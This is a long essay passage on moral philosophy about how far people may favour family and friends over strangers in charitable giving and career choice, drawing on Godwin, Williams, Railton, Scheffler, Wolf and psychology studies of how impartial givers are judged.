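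Godwin said that few people would blame him much if he saved his father from the fire without hesitating, because the feeling behind the rescue leads to a thousand other good actions. He added that the good of saving Fénelon has to outweigh any damage to the habit of loving one's father. He thought a man who saved Fénelon ought to do it out of love for him and for the millions he might benefit, since anyone who did it coldly would be "a monster". Godwin didn't say which man he would now save, but he regretted having chosen an author as his example, because the benefit of a book is too remote to stir the imagination.

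Smith, reviewing Parr's sermon in 1802, thought Godwin's principle was right and that his only mistake was to leave out the particular affections. He compared this to a ship's crew so devoted to the welfare of the ship that no sailor ever pulled a rope. He thought Parr's mistake was never to say what keeps the affections within bounds, even though family feeling can lead people into crime.

Smith's comparison works well as long as each sailor can reach only the ropes nearest him. Godwin made a similar assumption when he reasoned that for most of the day he could do more good for his family and friends than for anyone else. In 1801, a Londoner with a free evening could do almost nothing for a sick child in Bengal. Someone with a phone can now pay for a bed net in a few minutes, so the action that affection prompts is far less often the one that does the most good than it was for Godwin.

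### One thought too many

In *William Godwin and the defence of impartialist ethics*, Singer, Cannold and Kuhse (1995) conclude that the modern debate adds little to the one Godwin had with his critics. Godwin did anticipate much of it by separating a person's motive for an act from the criterion for judging it. But in his essay "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), the English philosopher Bernard Williams added a close examination of what a rescuer thinks.

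Williams discusses a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theory might permit him to save her and explain why. Williams objects that the man has "one thought too many" if he acts on the thought that she is his wife and that in situations like this a person may save his wife. She might have hoped that he would act only on the thought that she is his wife.

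This counts against a theory even when it recommends the right rescue. Godwin could answer that the husband should act from love and leave the justification to philosophers. But he also wanted people to consult the criterion as often as they pray, and a husband who had done so for years might well have the extra thought when his wife fell in the water.

Williams's example is an emergency in which two people could die and there is no time to think. Most giving is different. A couple choosing between spending $5,500 on a holiday and giving it for bed nets have weeks to decide, and by giving up two weeks at the beach they would save, on average, one child's life. Asking what else the money could do is not "one thought too many" in their case. The complaint has more force when they question the marriage itself in this way.

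### Juan's ticket

Peter Railton, an American philosopher, tried to meet Williams's objection in "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984). He was defending consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to their results. He describes two attentive husbands. When a friend praises John's care for his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help where they are especially well placed to, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne has reason to feel hurt. (Godwin, explaining in 1801 why he should attend to his child, said that he best understood the child's character and wants.)

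Juan, the other husband, says that he loves Linda and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. He defends this only when his friend asks about the needier people he could be helping. He says the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if they were always asking who needed help most. He adds that he can't always put his family first.

Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan doesn't calculate when he is with Linda, and he doesn't love her for the sake of the general good. But he would try to change his way of life if he came to believe it was morally indefensible. His concern for results constrains his life as a whole without being his reason for each act of kindness.

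Railton then gives Juan a harder case. Juan and Linda live in different cities and normally meet every other week. One week Linda seems low, so Juan decides to make an extra trip. He could instead send the fare to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton stipulates that the well would do more good, even after allowing for Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this and still goes to see her.

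By Railton's standard, Juan did the wrong thing, though he may still have the right character. He would stay at home and write the cheque only if he were less devoted to Linda, and he might then grow cynical and self-centred and do less good over his lifetime.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each extra trip does 10 units less good than the well would have done, and Juan's devotion leads him to do 100 units more good in a year than a colder man would. If he makes four extra trips in a year, his devotion still leaves the world 60 units better off. If he makes eleven, it leaves the world 10 units worse off, and he ought to try to change his disposition.

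Nobody knows whether devotion to particular people does at least as much good as it displaces, and Railton says only that it may. Like Godwin, he is guessing that people who love those close to them also do more for everyone else. The guess is plausible for someone who would otherwise burn out, but much less so for someone who could care a little less about his family and hardly notice the difference.

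Many people would also deny that the trip was wrong. They would say that Juan did exactly what a husband should, and that a theory is mistaken about marriage if it implies that he acted wrongly but that it would be better if he didn't change. A consequentialist can reply that we often have to judge an act separately from the character behind it. For example, it can be good for a firefighter to be brave enough to run into burning houses, even though she will sometimes run into one when she should have waited.

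Linda might also mind that Juan's devotion has a limit, since he would try to change their life together if it did enough harm. Most marriages have limits, and few people would want a husband who would rob a hospital for them. But it matters a great deal where the limit lies. Railton accepted that morality's demands on a person depend on how bad the world is and how much others are doing about it. If $5,500 can save a child, and most people who could give it don't, Juan may reach his limit sooner than Linda would like.

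### Duties that a relationship creates

Godwin and Railton both allow people to favour their families because it serves the general good. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler denies that special duties need that justification. In "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997), he argues that anyone who values a friendship for its own sake sees her friend's needs as giving her reasons to act that a stranger's equal needs do not. So people who have good reason to value a relationship also have responsibilities within it. On this view Juan may owe Linda the visit, and if he does, it is wrong to call the visit a forgivable error.

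Scheffler's view goes further than the claim that relationships are good and the world should have more of them. Suppose Juan's fare could bring together two other lonely couples. If he cared only about maximizing marital comfort, he should stay at home and pay for their tickets. Scheffler can explain why he shouldn't. Juan has a responsibility to Linda, and he can't meet it by helping other couples. The same problem arises for Pearlman's relationship goods if people treat them merely as something to increase.

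Many people's first reaction to Singer's pond fits this view. In *Getting Good*, Harry Levov (2026) remembers hearing about the pond while working on a farm with other young people. He asked himself why he should give money to someone halfway across the world he had no connection to. He tried to forget the parable, but it kept bothering him. Both reactions make sense on Scheffler's account. A stranger has no *special* claim on us because we have no connection to them, but we also have ordinary duties to strangers, and a drowning child has a strong claim on any passerby.

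The account doesn't tell Juan how to weigh these duties against each other. Linda is a bit low and the villagers are short of water, so his duty to his wife could be real and still be outweighed. Scheffler also took seriously the complaint, much like Pettigrew's, that special responsibilities unfairly benefit people who already have the advantage of the relationship.

### The order of love

Christians have long discussed these questions under the name *ordo amoris*, the right ordering of love. The phrase reached the news in January 2025, when J. D. Vance, the US vice president and a Catholic convert, defended the new administration's immigration policy on Fox News. He called it a Christian idea to love your family first, then your neighbours, community and fellow citizens, and only then turn to the rest of the world. When the British former politician Rory Stewart objected, Vance told him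 to look up *ordo amoris* and asked whether Stewart really thought he owed a stranger thousands of miles away as much as he owed his own children.

Pope Francis replied in February, without naming Vance, in a letter to the American bishops about mass deportations. He wrote that Christian love doesn't spread gradually outwards in circles. He thought people would find its true order by meditating on the Good Samaritan and on a love open to everyone.

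Both men could find support in the tradition. Augustine taught that people should love everyone equally, but that since nobody can help everyone, each should look after those brought closest by time, place or circumstance, as if they had been chosen by lot. This makes nearness a practical way of dividing the work, much as it was for Godwin, and gives people less reason to favour those nearby once they can help others far away. Thomas Aquinas gave relatives a stronger claim, but held that a person should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before his own father, if his father's need is less urgent.

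Vance's list leaves out urgency. A follower of Aquinas would feed his own hungry children before a stranger's, but he could hardly buy them a second games console while the stranger's children starved. Francis didn't claim that parents should treat all children alike. He and Vance were arguing about what a country owes to migrants, so neither said how a family should divide its money between itself and a malaria charity.

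In the foreword to *Effective Altruism and Religion*, edited by Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer, Lara Buchak reports that many Christians she spoke to feared that maximising lives saved leaves "no room to love one's neighbour as an individual". One contributor, Jakub Synowiec, defines a neighbour as anyone a person can personally affect, which now includes everyone alive, though he excludes people in the far future. Another, Mara-Daria Cojocaru, draws on Iris Murdoch to distinguish a public sphere, where simple ideas of the good and utilitarian rules seem to fit, from a private one, where love means paying close attention to a particular person. She thinks effective altruists often forget that people need close relationships to learn what is good.

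### Giving a share and living on the rest

Many effective altruists divide their lives roughly along Cojocaru's line, giving a fixed share of their income wherever it will do the most good and spending the rest as other people do. Godwin proposed something similar in 1801. He planned to spend part of each day preparing to help strangers, and hoped others would give some of their energy to distant countries and to "ages yet unborn".

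The EA Handbook (2020), in *Objections to effective altruism*, describes 10 percent of income as a common minimum and says that readers needn't neglect their personal relationships. Someone who earns $60,000 would give $6,000, enough to save about one life a year by GiveWell's estimate for bed nets. She would have $54,000 before tax for everything else, including celebrating her father's birthday and helping a neighbour fix a broken heater.

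A fixed share also partly answers Williams's objection. A donor who decides in January how much to give that year doesn't have to weigh every train ticket against helping to pay for a well. When her sister calls in tears, she can go to her without first considering whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

In *Solidarity Over Charity*, Pearlman says that moderate effective altruists could give 10 percent to effective charities and also take part in mutual aid, which seems to her an excellent way to do different kinds of good. But she argues that people who hold the strict view, that it is wrong to do less good than they could, can't accept this arrangement. She also suspects that the movement's organisations ask for 10 percent because nobody would sign up for more, not because they think it is enough.

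The EA Handbook answers that effective altruism doesn't necessarily require people to do everything they can. The survey figures Pearlman cites suggest that many effective altruists agree. Her argument doesn't apply to them.

People who do believe in a duty to maximise can give Singer's reply, which Pearlman quotes. Singer says that children thrive in close, loving families, that people can't love someone without caring more about that person than about others, and that effective altruists are "real people, not saints". Pearlman borrows Mouser's name for this position, "Stingy Partialism", and asks why it should apply only to people's own children. It needn't, because if parents do better work for the world when they love their children, the same may be true of people who love their friends or their town.

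But this reply justifies partiality only when it does at least as much good as it displaces, as with Juan's trips. A strict maximiser can't regard the remaining 90 percent as hers. If she could give another tenth without becoming miserable or less effective, she ought to. So Pearlman is right that such a person can't treat the compromise as settled, even if she ends up living much as a moderate does. The strict view also affects some people in practice. One reader of *effective altruism in the garden of ends*, a post on the movement's forum, credits it with ending many months of bleakness and self-loathing in 2022 that came from feelings like those it describes.

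Moderates have to explain why they may stop at a tenth. After the first $6,000, another $5,500 would save another child, whose life is worth as much as the first's. The philosopher Liam Murphy suggested in the 1990s that each person owes only the share that would be needed if everyone did their part. That share would be small, because many people could give. But suppose two children are drowning and one of the two bystanders walks away. Most people think the other should save both children, though her share was only one. Moderates can say that giving more than a tenth is admirable but optional. Most people believe something like this about their own money, but it's hard to show exactly where giving becomes optional.

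### Why a career is harder to divide

A ten percent standard is clear for income but not for a career. The EA Handbook's minimum standard is to give a tenth of one's income, shift one's career path to have substantially more impact, or do both, but it includes no percentage for the career shift. A tenth of an 80,000-hour working life would be about four years of full-time work. A few people could give that time in one block, or a surgeon might operate abroad for five weeks every year. But someone who wants to reform pandemic policy or run a research group may need to spend ten years in the same city before she can contribute much.

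A career also shapes the part of life that the compromise was supposed to leave alone. It largely determines where a person lives, when she gets home, who her neighbours are, and how often her children see their grandparents.

Suppose a woman earns $60,000 in her home town and has supper with her widowed father twice a week. A firm a thousand miles away offers her $160,000. She has pledged a tenth of her income and can keep the pledge in either job. She would give $6,000 a year if she stayed or $16,000 if she moved, and the extra $10,000 would save nearly two more children a year. She can split her pay between her father and strangers, but she has to choose one town. If she decides impartially, she will move and see her father perhaps four times a year instead of about a hundred, whereas if she decides out of affection, she will stay and give up the chance to save those additional children.

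Railton's example contains the same problem, though he doesn't examine it. Juan and Linda already live in different cities, so visiting her costs Juan money that could help dig a well. Railton asks whether Juan should buy the extra ticket, but whatever took the couple to different cities has deprived them of far more time together than missing one weekend would.

Williams's worry applies here too. Linda wouldn't like to hear that Juan had turned down a job abroad because, on balance, their marriage made him more productive. But couples have to talk about jobs, and they can do so without insulting each other. Part of the difference may be that they decide together. When Juan and Linda discuss what they both want to do with their lives, she is helping to make the choice, and he isn't weighing her up in private. The woman with the job offer could talk to her father in the same way, and he might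 tell her to take it.

Scheffler's view gives her some guidance that an impartial calculation lacks. A calculation might count the friends she would make in the new city as replacements for those she left. But she already has responsibilities to her father, and none yet to people she hasn't met. If he is ill and has nobody else to care for him, she may owe it to him to stay, or at least to find a way to take him with her.

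In most cases, though, she is surely free to leave. People move away from their parents for a better salary, a warmer climate or a boyfriend, and few would say they had done wrong. It would be strange if those reasons justified moving but saving two children a year did not. Ordinary partiality is therefore a weaker objection to high-impact careers than critics may suppose, unless they would also criticise everyone who moves for money.

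She could try to apply the idea of a fixed share to her choice of work by setting her personal limits first. She might consider only jobs within an hour of her father that let her be home by six, then take the one in which she expects to do the most good. This protects their suppers, but how much good she gives up depends on where she lives. In London she might give up very little, while in a town with few employers she might give up nearly all the good her work could have done. A moderate can accept that loss, as she accepts keeping nine tenths of her income. A strict maximiser would have to reconsider the limits whenever a better job came up, so they would not reliably protect her time with her father.

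## How results are weighed against the character of the giver

The woman with the job offer would stay near her father for his sake, but Brooks thought people like Trigg also had to worry about their own. The last danger he raised, and the one he considered most important, was that someone who goes to Wall Street mainly to earn money for charity may become "a machine for the redistribution of wealth". Brooks wrote that a human life is an end in itself, not just a means to produce outcomes. People judge their friends by whether they *are* good as well as by whether they have done good. He quoted the novelist Frederick Buechner's advice to find the place "where your deep gladness and the world's deep hunger meet". He thought people were more likely to "cultivate a deep soul" if they put themselves in the middle of whatever engaged them most seriously.

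80,000 Hours replied by asking whether it was more important for Trigg to cultivate a deep soul than to save hundreds of lives. It also asked why people should put their own lives so far ahead of everyone else's if every human life is an end in itself. It doubted that Trigg's soul was shallow, since he gave up luxuries he could easily have had and thought hard about how to be useful. Trigg could plausibly save hundreds of lives, given enough time. He would reach two hundred in ten years at the twenty a year he expected to save, or in about twenty-two years at the nine a year that GiveWell's current figure implies.

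The two sides mean different things by "an end in itself". 80,000 Hours means that each life has great value, so saving more lives is better. Brooks means that living well involves more than bringing about good results. His objection must go beyond taking a job for the money. A man who drives a night bus to feed his children uses his working hours as a means, but hardly anyone would say that he has turned himself into a means, and Trigg does much the same for other people's children.

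### What a good character might be worth

Character could matter because of its effects. If Trigg saves nine people a year for thirty years, he saves 270, but if his work hardens him and he stops giving after five years, he saves 45. Effective altruists can accept this without changing their view, and only need to know how often donors harden and stop giving.

Character could also matter in itself. A critical essay on the movement in The New Atlantis cites the Gospel story of a poor widow who donates a few pennies. Jesus praises her above the rich, who gave more, because she gave all she had to live on. The essay suggests that committed effective altruists believe they have outdone both the widow and the rich, since they give out of their wealth, give a larger share than other rich people, and do far more good with it. Still, people can admire the widow without assuming that her gift helped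 anyone.

80,000 Hours' question is hardest for people who admire her, because they have to decide how much the qualities they admire should count. It would be terrible to tell two hundred families that a stranger could have saved their children but chose to become a deeper person instead. But two hundred lives would outweigh almost anything else in one person's life, including a marriage or a career in music, so the comparison isn't a problem only for people who choose to become deeper.

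Or character might limit what anyone can ask of a person. On this view, a chemist who refuses to make weapons needn't show that his conscience outweighs a certain number of lives, because his conscience isn't one of the things being weighed. Bernard Williams made the best-known argument of this kind, using a story about a job offer.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The story comes from Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his 1973 book with the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the research will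 continue without him, and that the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will probably push the work along faster. He wants George to have the post partly because the rival's zeal worries him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

This is a replaceability argument, made almost forty years before 80,000 Hours existed. Suppose George would advance the research by three units a year and his rival by ten. George would hold the research back by seven units a year by taking the job, and he would also support his children. As with MacAskill's doctors, this calculation leaves out what the rival does next. If the rival finds a post in another weapons laboratory, George may not have slowed weapons research at all. Williams sets such complications aside and says that, if the case is as he describes it, a utilitarian will think it obvious that George should accept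 the job.

Williams thinks George should refuse. If only results matter, he argues, people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. George would then be as responsible for his rival's extra research as if he had done it himself. Williams objects that the doctrine lets the rival's intentions decide what George must do with his life, since George could refuse with a clear conscience if the rival were lazy.

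Williams also objects that the argument requires George to set aside his convictions. People could drop many of their projects without much regret, but they build their lives around a few, which Williams calls commitments. A utilitarian will weigh George's satisfaction in keeping his commitment against everyone else's satisfactions and find that theirs are greater. Williams thinks it absurd to expect a man to set aside his deepest convictions whenever others' satisfactions outweigh his own, because his actions would no longer come from what he believes. Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

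Williams doesn't think it helps for a utilitarian to count the misery George would feel in the job. If taking the job really is the best thing to do, then George's guilt is irrational from a utilitarian point of view, and one man's irrational guilt can't count for much. George would feel guilty because he thinks the work is wrong, so he wouldn't regard the guilt as just an unpleasant side effect of the job.

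Williams allows that results may sometimes outweigh integrity. In his other example, Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and the captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, though he doesn't find this obvious. He wonders why Jim's case differs from George's, and suggests that it may matter that the people at risk are "actual, and there", rather than hypothetical, in the future or merely elsewhere.

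An effective altruist would object to his phrase "merely elsewhere", because a child with malaria in Congo is as real as the villagers. If saving nineteen lives can probably outweigh a man's horror of killing, it can presumably also outweigh a preference for more fulfilling work. Trigg's donations would save nineteen people in a little over two years.

Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, describes another utilitarian reply. Utilitarians say George should also ask whether his commitments are worth having, and that he can answer only by applying the utilitarian principle. It is reasonable to ask this of him. A man who has built his life around keeping foreigners out of his town would feel torn if asked to help house refugees, but his integrity wouldn't make it right to refuse. So the case for George depends partly on his being right, or at least reasonable,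 about the weapons. But he can judge that without a utilitarian calculation, as many people do when they condemn poison gas.

### George compared with Trigg

| | George | Trigg |
|---|---|---|
| The work | Research on chemical and biological weapons | Trading software |
| His view of it | He opposes it | He chose it as his best way to help |
| Who would do it otherwise | A keener chemist | A programmer who would probably donate little |
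| How taking the job does good | It slows the research and supports his family | His pay buys bed nets |
| What it means for his commitments | He would act against one | He acts on one |
| Who wants him to take it | An older colleague | Trigg himself |

George's work would be harmful, and at most he could hope to do less harm than his rival, whereas Trigg's plan can succeed without his work harming anyone. Even Brooks writes that there is nothing wrong with working at a hedge fund.

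The difference in their commitments matters more. Williams says that people can commit themselves to a cause as well as to a person or a career, and Trigg seems to have committed himself to saving lives. If so, Williams's argument protects him. A friend who told Trigg to leave the firm and go to Bangladesh for the good of his soul would be asking him to step aside from the project he had built his life around. Brooks could reply that this project isn't visible in Trigg's daily work. That's true, but a woman who cleans offices and sends her wages home to her parents can be deeply committed to them even if she sees no connection between them and the cleaning itself.

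Someone whose only commitment is to do the most good gets less protection. If she works on malaria today, she has to drop it as soon as something else scores higher, so other people's needs and plans determine what she does, just as the rival's zeal would determine what George does. She might answer that maximising is her deepest commitment, and Williams can't easily deny this. But he points out that it can't be everyone's only project, because if all anyone wanted was for people to get what they want, there would be nothing to provide.

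### The law student

In *Defective Altruism* (2022), Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, describes hearing a graduate student who was sympathetic to effective altruism tell a law student that she shouldn't become a public defender, a lawyer who represents people too poor to hire one. The graduate student argued that she would do more good by joining a big corporate firm and giving most of her salary to a malaria charity, because somebody else would fill the defender's job but probably nobody else would give away the corporate salary. In Robinson's telling, this meant that by defending the poor she would be "essentially murdering" the people she could have saved. She became angry and frustrated, and the graduate student concluded that she couldn't handle his logic.

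This is a single conversation, reported by an opponent who calls the movement's philosophy repugnant, and the talk of murder is his paraphrase. The rest is the argument MacAskill published in 2013, and its arithmetic would hold for some lawyers. A lawyer who gave away $110,000 a year would save about twenty lives annually, by GiveWell's figure for bed nets. How much the clients she would have defended would lose depends on who got the defender's job instead, which neither student could have known.

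The accusation of murder depends on the strongest form of negative responsibility, and it applies to far too many people. As Robinson notes in passing, it also applies to everyone already on Wall Street who keeps the money. A corporate lawyer who gives nothing would be as guilty as the public defender, without having helped any poor defendants.

Without that accusation, the advice is a claim about which job does more good, and the woman could believe it and still say no. Her position is milder than George's, because nobody was asking her to do work she thought evil, at least as far as Robinson reports. But if she had gone to law school to defend poor people, the argument reduced her reason for being there to a preference that a high enough salary could outweigh. Her anger may have been a sign of what she thought right, as Williams describes in George. The graduate student could have asked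 her about it. She might have said that a state that locks people up owes them a decent lawyer, which is a claim about justice that the price of bed nets doesn't refute. Or she might have hated corporate law, in which case 80,000 Hours itself would now tell her to do something else.

### The charge of self-indulgence

Her critics could still say that she was putting her own conscience ahead of children's lives. George is open to the same charge. If he refuses the job, the weapons are developed sooner and his children go on suffering, but he will have had no part in the work. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described such people as having a "possessive attitude" towards their own virtue. Williams answered him in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*.

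Williams thinks the charge of self-indulgence is about motive. A self-indulgent person cares less about other people than about himself caring about them. A man may act out of love for Isolde, or out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. A generous woman thinks about what somebody needs and hardly at all about her own generosity. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. Williams imagines a man who abandons a dependant for the sake of the general welfare, but who seems to care most about his image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian.

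He then argues that integrity isn't a motive, or even a virtue. People show integrity when they act on what they care about most, and as they act they think about those things, not about their integrity. George might say that if the weapons must come, they won't come through him. He would then be refusing without explaining why. He may be afraid of contamination, too proud to let his rival's plans push him into making the weapons, or against making weapons that poison people.

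This clears George of vanity, but if he opposes the weapons because of what they do to people, he ought to want the research to go slowly, and he is the one person who can slow it. By refusing, he seems to care more about who makes the weapons than about how soon they exist. Williams could reply that people object to doing certain things themselves as well as to those things happening. A woman who won't betray a friend's secret doesn't change her mind because someone else is about to tell it more cruelly. That seems right about a secret, but it gets harder to believe as the harm to other people grows, and Williams himself thinks Jim should probably shoot. His essay shows that a refusal needn't be self-indulgent, but it doesn't settle whether the refusal is right.

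Some consequentialists would praise George's character and still call his refusal wrong, as Railton does with Juan's trip. Williams asks what this criticism means. If it's good that George has this character, and it made his refusal inevitable, then the criticism can't mean that he should have thought harder or that parents should raise their children differently. A consequentialist can say it means that things would have gone better if he had accepted, but George could agree with that without learning anything about how to live.

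Williams's distinction is a problem for Brooks too. A person who goes to Bangladesh to cultivate a deep soul is focused on herself and uses the dying children as a means to that end. Williams thinks that nobody can teach integrity directly, and that parents can only help a child come to care about something and give the child the strength to live by it. People probably gain depth in the same way, while thinking about something else. Brooks's advice to go where the thing you care about is happening may be sound, but gaining a deeper soul is a poor reason to follow it. Trigg does rather well by this standard, because he seems to have been thinking mostly about malaria.

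### Wolf's moral saints

George refuses to do one thing that morality might require of him. In *Moral Saints*, the American philosopher Susan Wolf (1982) considers what would become of someone who never refused. She defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. She says she doesn't know whether any exist, but she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are among them.

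Wolf describes two kinds of moral saint. The Loving Saint gladly devotes himself to others because their happiness makes him happy, while the Rational Saint wants what everyone else wants but gives it up out of duty. Both spend their time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam, so they have no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. Neither can feel comfortable with a sarcastic joke or an elaborate duck pâté. Wolf thinks such a life may seem "strangely barren".

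An Olympic swimmer's life is narrow too, but Wolf thinks the swimmer gives up other pleasures for something she loves more. A saint doesn't weigh his wish to be good against his other desires in this way, but uses it to decide which of them he may keep. Wolf doubts that the Loving Saint ever really loved fishing if he can cheerfully cancel his fishing trip whenever he has a duty to do something else.

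She concedes a good deal to utilitarians. The happiness that people and their neighbours gain from a fuller life is "pathetically small", she writes, compared with what they could do for the sick and starving. So utilitarians have no reason to give up their theory. They can even keep some hobbies that help them do more good, but they have to be ready to drop any that stop helping. They also have to value their hobbies as contributions to the general happiness, while someone who grows roses because they are beautiful might not swap them for a hobby that produced more happiness.

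Wolf doesn't think the saint is making a moral mistake. She says it would be absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was a morally better person than Katharine Hepburn. But she denies that it's always better to be morally better, and writes that "a person may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral." People can also ask what kind of person it would be good to be from what she calls "the point of view of individual perfection", which gives them reasons that don't depend on morality.

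Brooks needed a way to judge a life by more than its results, and Wolf's argument offers one. It doesn't help him much against Trigg, though, because it applies to people who think every hour and dollar must do as much good as possible. Trigg kept about half his pay, and nothing in his plan stopped him from taking up the oboe. Wolf's examples of excellence include a baseball star and a head chef, so she would hardly mind if he turned out to be a brilliant programmer who loved the work.

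Wolf's argument leaves open how much people may spend on themselves. An amateur oboist who pays $1,100 a year for lessons could save a child every five years with the money. Wolf shows that the oboist has a good reason to play and needn't apologise for it. But Wolf doesn't settle whether that reason is good enough to justify the expense, and doubts that any theory could determine when, and how much, people should be moral.

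Robert Adams (1984) argues in *Saints* that Susan Wolf had the wrong people in mind. He says the people we first think of as saints were "rarely dull" and fascinated almost everyone who had anything to do with them, and that there are joys only saints can know. His reply is a good corrective to Wolf's picture of a saint with no time to play the oboe or improve a backhand, but it relies on saints whom people remembered, and dull ones would have been easier to forget.

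### Good character as effective altruists see it

When 80,000 Hours defended Trigg's character, it pointed to his hard work, his independence of mind and the thought he gave to using his talents. Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola, who study the psychology of effective altruism, have since given a fuller account of such virtues in their essay "Virtues for Real-World Utilitarians". Nobody can calculate the effects of everything they do, so they recommend developing traits that lead people to do more good over a lifetime. They propose six: moderate altruism, concern for a wide range of beings, a focus on effectiveness, truth-seeking, collaborativeness and determination.

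Ordinary kindness includes something like a focus on effectiveness, though that focus may sound more like a management skill than a virtue. A father who gives his feverish daughter a herbal remedy and never checks whether her temperature has come down may feel very tender towards her, but his care is incomplete. The same could be true of a donor who has supported one charity for twenty years without ever wondering whether it helps anyone. If so, finding out what a gift achieves is part of being a kind person, and Brooks's contrast between doing good and being good is less sharp than it looks.

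Wolf would find the word "moderate" reassuring. But The New Atlantis argues that people can be moderate effective altruists only by borrowing from other ethical traditions, which the movement is committed to dismissing as irrational. A utilitarian can reply that people who demand too much of themselves may burn out, but this excuses only those who would burn out. The same limit applies to the strict maximiser's other 90 percent.

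Loyalty and gratitude aren't among the six virtues Schubert and Caviola recommend, though they aren't telling anyone to be disloyal. Experiments suggest that the traits that most increase a person's impact on the world differ from the ones her friends value most.

### How people judge impartial givers

In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) ran four studies with a total of 2,086 participants. For the first, they recruited 201 people online and analysed the answers of 192. Some read about Janet, an engineer who could spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families after a flood. Others read about Susan, who had won $2,000 and could pay for repairs to her grandson's car or give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers varied which choice the woman made, and participants rated her from 1 to 7.

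In the second study, 953 people judged a partner who had given an opinion on what a woman called Amy should do. Amy's dilemma was like Janet's or Susan's for about 460 of them. For the rest, it was whether to kill somebody to save several others, such as by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley.

The table gives the average ratings for the family dilemmas. The effect size, *d*, is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

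| Rating | Study 1: chose family | Study 1: chose strangers | *d* | Study 2: chose family | Study 2: chose strangers | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a friend | 6.10 | 5.05 | 0.87 | 5.39 | 4.78 | 0.50 |
| As a spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 | 0.97 | 5.25 | 4.55 | 0.54 |
| As a boss | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0.00 | 4.75 | 4.70 | 0.04 |
| As a political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 | 0.42 | 4.08 | 4.46 | 0.26 |
| Loyalty | 6.55 | 4.64 | 1.61 | 5.95 | 4.50 | 1.15 |
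| Morality | 5.91 | 5.93 | 0.02 | 5.10 | 5.04 | 0.05 |

Participants preferred people who chose to help family when picking a friend or spouse, but preferred people who chose to help strangers when picking a political leader. They saw no difference in how moral the two were. In the first study, they also thought the woman who helped strangers was colder (*d* = 0.81), but this difference disappeared in the second.

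In the second study, participants also played a game with real money. They could send up to 30 cents to their partner, the researchers doubled whatever they sent, and the partner could return some of it. They sent 18.5 cents on average to a partner who favoured family and 18.6 cents to one who favoured strangers, and they expected slightly more back from the one who favoured strangers. But they rated partners who would kill one person to save several as far less moral (*d* = 1.04) and sent them less money. So participants didn't treat someone who gives impartially like someone who kills for the greater good.

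Participants still rated people who chose strangers above the scale's midpoint of 4, which suggests they thought these people would make fairly good friends. They may also have been reacting to the explanation as much as the choice. In the second study, the impartial partner said that bringing happiness to more people was "more important than any duties she has to her grandson". Someone could give the same $500 to charity without giving such a chilling reason.

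These studies also made people choose between a relative and strangers, but Trigg wasn't refusing to mend anybody's car. Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young found in 2020 that people gave more moral credit for helping a stranger than for helping a relative when the helper wasn't choosing between them. When the helper did have to choose, people thought worse of someone who helped the stranger than of someone who helped the relative, unless the helper had a role that called for impartiality. In four studies published in 2022, Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues found that people thought it less acceptable to help distant people when this meant not helping closer ones, even if it did more good. Participants were also less willing to cooperate with the helper.

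On this evidence, the woman who leaves her father for a better-paid job has more to fear from other people's opinions than Trigg does. Her friends may wonder whether she would leave them too. An effective altruist should count this harm, since people who lose their friends' trust are likely to be unhappier and less useful.

It doesn't follow that she would be wrong to go. Everett and colleagues suggest that people want friends and partners who will help them even when they could do more good elsewhere. That is a sensible preference, but participants were imagining themselves as people who would benefit from her loyalty. Nobody asked them to imagine being the mother of a child who needed a bed net. They also rated the same woman lower as a wife and higher as a president, and whether her donation was wrong can't depend on which role they pictured her in.

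## Whether the work changes the worker

Participants in those experiments judged a woman by one weekend or one cheque, but Brooks's first warning to people like Trigg was about what happens over years. In the column that the Las Vegas Sun reprinted, he gives two reasons why a trader who starts out caring about malaria might stop. He says that everything people do changes them slightly, and that every hour they spend with others makes them more like those others. If what someone does all day is very different from what they care about most, Brooks expects the daily activity to change what they care about, so that the trader becomes "more hedge fund, less malaria".

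Brooks is describing a loss of purpose here, since he sees nothing wrong with working at a hedge fund. But he also calls taking a job just for the money "corrosive", even if the money goes to charity rather than sports cars, and that sounds worse than losing interest. A donor could forget about malaria and stay honest, or start to cheat and keep giving, so evidence that bankers cheat doesn't show that donors stop giving.

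80,000 Hours conceded that the worry was real and offered better evidence for it than Brooks had. It cited research, collected in Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*, on how strongly people's social groups affect their behaviour. It advised picking a firm with enough altruistic colleagues, spending free time with other altruists, and announcing publicly how much one intends to give. It thought the people who had recently started earning to give were in no danger, though it admitted that it was still early.

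This advice improves the company a trader keeps but does little about her work. If she spends three hours every Thursday evening with other donors, she still spends fifty hours a week at a trading desk. If Brooks is right that the activity itself changes people, a few good friends may not be enough to prevent that change.

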